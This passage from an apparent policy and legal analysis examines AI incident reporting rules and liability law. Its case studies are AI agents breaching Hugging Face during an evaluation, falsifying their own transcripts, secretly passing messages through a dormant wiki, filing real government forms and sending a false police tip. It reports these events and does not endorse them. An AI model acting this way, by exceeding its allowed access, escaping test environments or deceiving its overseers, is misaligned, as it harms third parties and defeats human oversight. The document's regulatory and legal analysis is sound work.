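| EU, Article 55 and the code | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | Not by themselves | "Without undue delay"; the code sets limits in days | Chain of events and root cause analysis | Not required |
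| California | Critical safety incident | Only some cases of deception | 15 days or 24 hours | Why the event qualifies | Not required |
| New York and Illinois | Essentially the same as California | Only some cases of deception | 72 hours | Brief summary | Not required for an incident |

### The Hugging Face breach under these rules

California did not require a report on the summer's best-known AI incident. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's emergency services office, testified that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The office later said that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. The lawmaker who chaired the hearing said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

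Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, were less certain. The breach caused no deaths or injuries, so only the provision on deception could apply. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but this was hard to prove without knowing whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The evaluation was arguably not "designed to elicit" deception, because it measured hacking skill. The hardest condition to meet was the increase in catastrophic risk.

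Some of the missing evidence appeared 16 days after the hearing, when METR reported that agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts. This strengthens the case that the agents used deception, but it does not settle whether catastrophic risk increased. Arnold and Llerena mainly criticize the law for making reporting depend on facts that often emerge only through an investigation, when reports are meant to reveal such facts.

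OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, but commentators disagree about whether it had to. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* notes that the model was unreleased and the evaluation internal, which would put the breach outside the Act. But the exemption does not cover real-world testing, and MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes from a closed test and affects real systems.

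The severity of the breach is also disputed. Fischer and Presta point out that it did not clearly cause any of the four kinds of harm in the Act. The Commission's guidelines treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they are not binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) say in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but future ones may not be.

Whether the exemption applies, and so whether OpenAI had a legal duty to report, could depend on which models' agents contributed to the breach. The research model that did most of the damage had never been released, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents on the message board, was already on the market. If Sol's agents contributed, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that the whole event was research on an unreleased model.

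The AI Office has done more than receive OpenAI's notice. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had volunteered documents, but the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the topics of such requests include security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The AI Office can threaten a fine, whereas METR could only ask OpenAI for more data. But EU rules do not require an independent outside investigation, and the topics Virkkunen listed suggest an inquiry that is more about safeguards than about who approved the restart of testing in July.

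Reporting of other incidents in Europe has been uneven. OpenAI filed a report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months and used roughly 18,000 posts to pass messages. The Commission would not disclose when it received the report, so the public cannot judge whether it met the "undue delay" standard. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says that OpenAI filed no formal report on the "RubyGems" incident, and that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require one.

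### Voluntary disclosure and its delays

Much of what the public knows about such events comes from voluntary disclosure. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and described the impact as minimal. It did not name the organisations, partly because they had asked it not to, and limited the details of each case to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

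*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two of the cases more clearly. A model that was supposed to complete a practice copy of a government form found the real one when the copy failed to load. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department in May and August, none of which the department processed. In July, another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of about two months.

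A legal deadline would probably not have shortened that delay much, because deadlines usually run from the moment a company discovers an incident. Anthropic seems to have told the police within about two weeks of noticing, and most of the delay came before it noticed. Outside researchers, not OpenAI, discovered the takeover of the German wiki. Automated monitoring misses many faults in ordinary AI services too. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents. Rules that require companies to look for incidents, such as the EU's duty of post-market monitoring, may therefore matter as much as rules on reporting them.

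Reporting deadlines are more useful when a company already knows about an incident. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a portal for Medicare statistics, and then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised for completing its internal investigation before sharing preliminary findings. Fischer and Presta also report that Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and only after a newspaper asked.

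Voluntary disclosure also lets a company choose which questions to answer. In August, members of Congress asked Anthropic whether anyone had noticed unusual network traffic before it discovered its earlier incidents, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. The company's reply did not address the question, so they asked again in a follow-up letter, which the Office of Representative Casar published.

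### The White House demand and the October practices

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report when an agent breaks out of its test environment. According to Hoefer, after Anthropic's October disclosure, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report any incident with their models immediately and repair the damage quickly. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process. The demand is stricter than any state deadline, but no law backs it, so its effect depends mainly on political pressure. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026 that would address independent evaluation and reporting.

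The incident practices that NIST and two security agencies published that October are also voluntary, but they define incidents more usefully than the state laws do. In Hoefer's summary, a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the measures its operator uses to limit the task or preserve human oversight, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. A "control near-miss" creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. Companies have channels for reporting both.

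The breach of Hugging Face easily fits this definition, and some of the warnings that OpenAI's staff saw in May and June might too. Applying the definition still requires one causal judgement, because an agent that follows an attacker's hidden instructions has not caused a control incident. To tell whether an agent was following such instructions, a company needs records of everything it read. The practices therefore call for tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of the agent's actions, a root cause analysis and stronger controls before the system resumes operation. Tamper-resistant logs would have removed METR's doubts about falsified transcripts.

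### Proposals for wider reporting and independent investigation

GovAI, a research organisation, examined the state and EU rules in September 2026. Its paper *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* makes seven recommendations, most of which correspond to a problem from that summer.

| Recommendation | Problem it could have reduced |
|---|---|
| Include near misses in mandatory reporting | OpenAI had warnings in May and June but no clear duty to report them |
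| Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | The model mainly responsible for the breach was never released |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | METR could examine only what OpenAI agreed to |
| Require more reliable ways of tracing agents to their operators | Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | Most transcripts METR received were incomplete |
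| Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports | OpenAI delayed telling Australia until it had finished its own inquiry |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | The public has only OpenAI's account of its remedies |

Wider reporting is the easiest of these to justify. If California had required reports of near misses during testing, OpenAI might have had to report the June alarm before the attack. The report might not have prevented the attack, since staff had already investigated the alarm and let the run continue, but a regulator could have asked what they had found and why they did not stop the run.

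*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes combining mandatory reports from companies with voluntary ones and reports from the public. It also proposes a permanent, independent board to investigate the root causes of significant incidents and make safety recommendations, much as the NTSB does after transport accidents. The board would choose its own questions, which METR could not do. To match the NTSB, it would also need the power to demand evidence from every company involved, including testing partners, cloud providers and victims.

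It is less clear who should receive the reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* compares nine safety-critical industries and finds differences between systems run by regulators and those run by other agencies. AI incident reporting could copy the division in American aviation, where pilots report their mistakes to NASA rather than the regulator. Companies would report near misses to a body that studies them, and serious harm to a regulator. But companies may be less candid than pilots, because an incident report could affect their share price or a lawsuit even if no regulator acts on it.

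### Cost, secrecy and early conclusions

Companies have reason to worry about the burden, because one failure can trigger several reports. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026) explains that European and British data-protection law requires a report of a personal data breach even when no human attacker was involved. The Commission's guidance therefore has to explain how Article 73 interacts with other reporting duties, as DLA Piper (2025) notes. Arnold and Llerena suggest short notices for urgent incidents, with fuller reports later, and periodic reports for most of the rest. They also warn that a duty triggered by a risk assessment could encourage companies to assess risks less thoroughly, unless the law sets a minimum standard for assessments.

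Regulators may not have enough experts to use what they receive. In August 2026, the EU unit with the new powers over advanced models had 36 people, according to The Next Web. Even METR's investigators had to leave most of the reading in a single inquiry to AI agents. Mandatory reports of every near miss could overwhelm a small office. A sensible compromise would be to keep most reports brief and fully investigate only the most serious or surprising cases, using outside specialists hired by the regulator rather than the developer.

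Fast reporting also increases the risk of wrong causal claims. Anthropic wanted to disclose its earlier incidents quickly, and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) later corrected both the number of incidents and the account of the models' motives. OpenAI made the opposite mistake in Australia by waiting for its investigation to finish before reporting. Under a staged system like the one in the EU's code, companies don't have to choose between speed and accuracy, because the first report can describe what happened and later ones can explain why. It works best if the company labels its early explanations as provisional and the regulator publishes the corrections as prominently as the original claims.

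Deciding how much of a report to publish is difficult because publication can help attackers, reveal trade secrets or expose users' data. Yet Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict agencies from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of AI, since a warning does little good if only one state office has it. Much of the useful analysis of the Hugging Face breach came from outsiders who could read the published facts. Regulators could share full reports with one another in confidence and publish versions without technical details that would help an attacker.

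Companies also fear that a candid report will become evidence against them. Hoefer points out that an account of what engineers knew, and when, is as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent a repeat. The Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, goes further and suggests safe harbours that would protect companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme, paired with legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

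It is hard to decide how much a safe harbour should protect. If it covered the failure itself, a company could escape a claim for damages by reporting promptly, and the people it harmed would bear the loss. A narrower safe harbour would keep the company's written analysis out of court but let litigants use the logs, test results and emails, much as American law separates the NTSB's conclusions from its factual reports. Engineers could then write frankly about what they think went wrong, and a court could still examine the evidence.

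## Liability law and the proof of causation

A court that obtains the logs, test results and emails still has to decide what they prove. In most claims for damages, the claimant bears the burden of proving that the defendant breached a duty of care or supplied a defective product, that the breach or defect caused the claimant harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. If the evidence leaves causation open, the claimant normally loses.

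Sometimes this burden is light. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt to book at full price and claim the reduction for bereaved travellers within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy did not allow claims after travel. Before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, it denied responsibility for the chatbot's advice. The tribunal took this as a suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and rejected the argument. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, and awarded C$650.88 in damages. Moffatt had a screenshot of the advice, and the tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare. This was enough to prove causation without establishing why the chatbot was wrong.

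### Why the link is usually harder to prove

Unlike Moffatt, the refused loan applicant cannot see the faulty output. The bank and its vendor hold the model, the logs and the test results, and without them she may be unable to show even that the software made a mistake. Even with them, she may be unable to prove a design defect. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) explains that such defects are hard to prove when nobody can trace an output to specific programming.

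When several companies contribute to a system, the claimant may be able to prove that one of them caused the harm but not which one. A failure may also not recur when experts rerun the system. If an agent behaves properly in 99 reruns out of 100, the defendant will present this as evidence that the agent is safe, but the claimant may have encountered the rare failure.

### Disclosure and presumptions

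*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) is the most detailed attempt to ease these problems. It revises EU product liability law and explicitly covers software. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date that a correction in May made one day earlier. Member states have until 9 December that year to write it into national law. If a country misses the deadline, claimants there cannot sue a company directly under the directive, because EU directives alone do not impose duties on private parties.

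Under Article 9, if a claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would help a claimant facing an agent's transcript millions of tokens long.

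Under Article 10, the claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the court must presume some of these in certain situations:

| What the court presumes | When |
|---|---|
| Defect | The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, the product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or an obvious malfunction caused the damage |
| Causal link | The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect |
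| Defect, causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that what remains unproven is likely |

The defendant can rebut each presumption. The directive's stated reason for easing the claimant's burden of proof is that manufacturers "have expert knowledge and are better informed than the injured person" (quoted in the National Law Review).

European courts had already moved in this direction. According to Mondaq, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2015 that a pacemaker or implanted defibrillator could be defective because its product group failed unusually often, without proof that the particular device was faulty. Someone harmed by an unreliable version of an AI agent might use the same argument. In 2017 the court allowed national judges to infer defect and causation in vaccine cases from serious, specific and consistent evidence, even without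 scientific consensus.

The presumptions have gaps. A company that never kept logs has nothing to disclose, so the penalty for withholding evidence may not affect it. A breach of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems could trigger the safety-rule presumption, but those rules do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The claimant would then have to rely on the presumption in the last row of the table, and the directive does not define its term "likely". If "likely" means a probability above 50 per cent, the presumption adds little in Ireland, where civil courts already use that standard. It could matter more in Germany, where the judge must normally be convinced that a fact is true.

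### One claim with and without a presumption

Suppose a man pays for an AI agent to remove duplicate photographs from his private cloud storage, and the whole archive disappears after an update. The company admits that the update introduced a fault that could delete originals, but argues that he might have lost the archive anyway, because customers also lost files before the update. The rate of losses rose from 1 to 1.5 per 1,000 customers after the update.

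These are the same rates as in the earlier example of a software update. Given these rates, the probability that the update caused this loss is between 0.33 and 1, because the update may also have fixed older faults. The court requires a probability above 0.5.

Without a presumption, he has to show that the update probably caused the loss. A range that starts at 0.33 does not show this, so his claim fails.

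Under Article 10, the court presumes that the defect caused the loss, because missing files are typical of this defect. The company must then show that the update probably did not cause the loss. A range that extends to 1 does not show that either, so the claimant wins on the same evidence.

The presumption matters most when nobody has records that would settle what caused the loss. If a log shows that the archive vanished an hour before the agent started, the company can rebut the presumption. If the log instead shows the agent deleting the originals, the claimant could have won without the presumption.

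### Strict liability and its gaps

Liability under the directive is strict, so a manufacturer can owe compensation without having been careless, even for product behaviour it did not foresee. When deciding whether a product is defective, the court must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after release. A manufacturer can usually escape liability if the defect arose after release, but not if it came from software or updates under the manufacturer's control.

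A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that, given the state of scientific knowledge, nobody could have discovered the defect. This defence could become important for AI, where developers may rely on it when a model does something unexpected. Claimants will reply that more testing would have revealed the problem. Member states can exclude the defence for some products.

The directive covers only people, not companies, and only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used for work. It would therefore help neither the company that lost its customer database nor the refused loan applicant, who lost only money and an opportunity. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise says that companies selling AI agents under their own brand are liable for harm to people but not for lost money. It notes that JPMorgan leaves an agent's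 financial losses with the customer.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped in some of these cases. The European Commission put it forward in 2022 for fault-based claims under national law. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a relevant duty, the court could have presumed that the breach influenced the AI's output. The applicant would still have had to prove that there was a breach and that the output caused her harm.

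The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that EU lawmakers are divided over whether to bring such rules back. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, talks with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the difficulty of assigning responsibility among several companies.

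California has made a narrower change. Since January 2026, Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316) has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. An argument like Air Canada's would probably fail there at once. However, defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or point to someone else's fault, and AB 316 does not make the causal link any easier to prove.

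### Shared liability and the Tesla verdict

When several companies are liable for the same damage under the EU directive, the injured person can recover the full amount from any of them. The company that pays can then seek contributions from the others. This protects claimants who cannot tell how much each component contributed. A manufacturer owes no less when a third party helped cause the damage, but a court can reduce an award if the injured person was at fault.

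*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how much this rule matters. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. While he reached for his phone, the car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent (Marquette University Law School, 2025).

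The jury valued the loss to Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), and Tesla's share of that is about $19.5 million. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that Tesla owes Angulo $23.1 million, which implies a total of $70 million for him. Compensation for the parents and Angulo totals $129 million, of which Tesla must pay about $42.6 million. McGee, the driver, had settled with them before the trial. Under the EU's rule, a liable manufacturer would owe the victims the full $129 million, less anything they had already received, and would have to pursue the driver for his share.

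The jurors divided the fault by judgement rather than by calculation. If the crash required both McGee's inattention and a defect in Autopilot, the Shapley value would assign half to each. The jurors could also consider how badly each party had behaved. Tesla argued that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers" (Stempel, 2026). But the jury also heard evidence of other Autopilot accidents, which Tesla had tried to exclude as too dissimilar.

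The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the award or cap the punitive damages at three times the compensation, according to 快科技, a Chinese technology site, in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). That cap would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million.

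### The ChatGPT cases

Causation is harder to prove when the harm depends on how a person responded to a conversation. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence.

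OpenAI replied that the teenager's full chat history showed ChatGPT had not caused his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that he had described having suicidal thoughts years before he used the chatbot, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

California's courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, even if it was not the only one. An existing illness therefore does not rule out a further cause, and a warning does not cancel the effect of a harmful reply. But the family must still link OpenAI's design decisions to the replies, and the replies to his death.

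Experts might test the first of these links by rerunning the same version of the model from points in the conversation, with and without a particular safeguard. They could not do the same for the boy, so a jury would have to infer from the messages, his history and expert testimony how he would have responded, much as the tribunal inferred that Moffatt would not have flown.

In February 2026, a San Francisco court agreed to coordinate twelve cases against OpenAI, as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reported. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) includes the Raine case. In August, the judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The cases were still being organised a year after the Raine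 family sued.

Foreseeability is likely to be another point of dispute. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes the company's defence in a suit over a mass shooting in Florida. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. AB 316 would still allow this type of argument in California.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face breach

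On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI engaged in unfair competition and created a public nuisance. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards, ignored or missed warnings, and lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

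Bonta wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, impose penalties and make the company give up related profits, so he does not have to prove how much any particular victim lost. For the claim about misleading statements, the state needs to show only that the statements were likely to deceive people. The nuisance claim still requires the state to show a link between OpenAI's conduct and a danger to the public.

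OpenAI's account of the warnings in May, June and July could help the state show that the attack was foreseeable. But the complaint is not a neutral summary. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it, whereas OpenAI's technical report describes an earlier internal alert. A court would have to examine the original messages to resolve the discrepancy.

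The attorney general also accuses OpenAI of thwarting his investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. If the dispute over documents continues, a judge can decide what OpenAI must hand over.

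### Liability after harm or regulation before it

The economist Steven Shavell set out the classic comparison in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works well when companies understand their risks better than regulators do, because the prospect of paying damages gives them a reason to use that knowledge. It can also be cheaper to administer, since courts get involved only after harm occurs. Regulation works better when a company could not pay for the harm it might cause or would probably escape a suit.

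Both weaknesses could be serious for AI. Suppose a developer with assets of $2 billion releases a model that has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $10 billion in harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, so it would be worth spending $50 million a year to remove the risk. But the developer can lose no more than it owns, which limits its expected liability to 0.01 × $2 billion, or $20 million a year. If victims could prove causation only half the time, the figure would fall to $10 million. Both amounts are less than the precaution would cost, so the threat of a suit would not justify it.

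Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposes a way to strengthen liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a company causes modest harm in a way that reveals a risk too large to insure, a court should add punitive damages for that risk. In simplified form:

punitive damages = expected uninsurable harm / probability of a warning case

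If a release carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm is $10 million. If it also has a 1 in 100 chance of producing a smaller case that reaches court, the damages in that case should be $1 billion. The company then faces the cost of the catastrophic risk while it still exists and can pay.

The Hugging Face breach looks like the kind of warning Weil has in mind, but the damages would be difficult to calculate because a court would have to estimate how likely the same conduct was to lead to something far worse. METR recommends that investigators examine this question, but the breach inquiry did not. If the true chance of catastrophe were 1 in a million, the damages in the example should be $100 million instead of $1 billion. Existing law is another obstacle. Under a limit of three times compensation, like the one the three attorneys general want for Tesla,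 a court could add only $3 million in a warning case with $1 million in ordinary damages.

Critics of relying on liability also point to delay and irreversible harm. More than seven years after the crash in *Benavides*, the parties were still arguing over the award, and AI developers may replace a model several times in that period. No payment can undo a death, or a disaster that destroys the courts that would order compensation and the companies that would pay it. These are good reasons for rules that apply in advance to the most dangerous activities, but they are less persuasive when a small payment remedies the harm, as with a chatbot's mistake about a fare.

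Regulators have their own difficulties, including a shortage of experts, and may not know which precautions to require. Shavell thought it was often best to use both liability and regulation. The EU directive connects the two by presuming that a product is defective when it breaches a relevant safety rule. Injured people can then rely on the regulator's standard without having to prove what a careful company would have done.

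### What insurers need to know

Insurance can address Shavell's concern about companies that cannot pay damages, but it weakens their incentive to be careful unless safer companies pay lower premiums. To set premiums this way, insurers need to know why systems fail. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI risk currently falls under older policies that neither mention AI nor charge for the risk. Some insurers have begun to exclude it, which leaves businesses without cover.

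AI agents change so quickly that past claims are a poor guide to pricing insurance for them. Trout and colleagues want insurers to share incident data, test systems before covering them, and encourage or require structured forensic reports before settling major claims. They cite the Closed Claims Project, which pooled malpractice claims and helped doctors reduce deaths. The lead author works for an AI underwriting company and so has an interest in the proposal.

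A finding about causes can also determine how much an insurance policy pays. Suppose a faulty model update costs 400 businesses $100,000 each, and their supplier's insurance pays up to $10 million per event. The insurer pays $10 million if the losses count as one event because they share a cause, but $40 million if each loss counts separately. Shared causes are particularly worrying because three companies provide the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments. A single fault could affect most of an insurer's customers, even if it has thousands of them in different industries.

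### Evidence for a repair and evidence for damages

An engineer can act on much weaker evidence than a court can. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a missing approval step is causing a failure that costs a company €1 million a year. Adding the step for €10,000 is an easy decision, because the expected saving is €200,000 in the first year. A court could not hold the person who left out the step liable on a 20 per cent chance. The law partly recognises this difference. American courts generally do not accept a later repair as proof of earlier negligence, and under the EU directive a product is not defective merely because the manufacturer later improved it.

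Evidence that supports a change in training may not be enough to establish liability. When Anthropic trained a branch of Claude Mythos 5 with more exercises in accepting failure, its reasoning became less biased in simulated scenarios. That is a good reason to restore the exercises, but someone harmed by the original model would have to show that the exercises would probably have made it hold back in that particular run. A negligence claim would also require showing that leaving them out was careless given what Anthropic knew. In Moffatt's case, by contrast, the tribunal had all it needed to award damages, but an engineer could not have used its decision to fix the chatbot.
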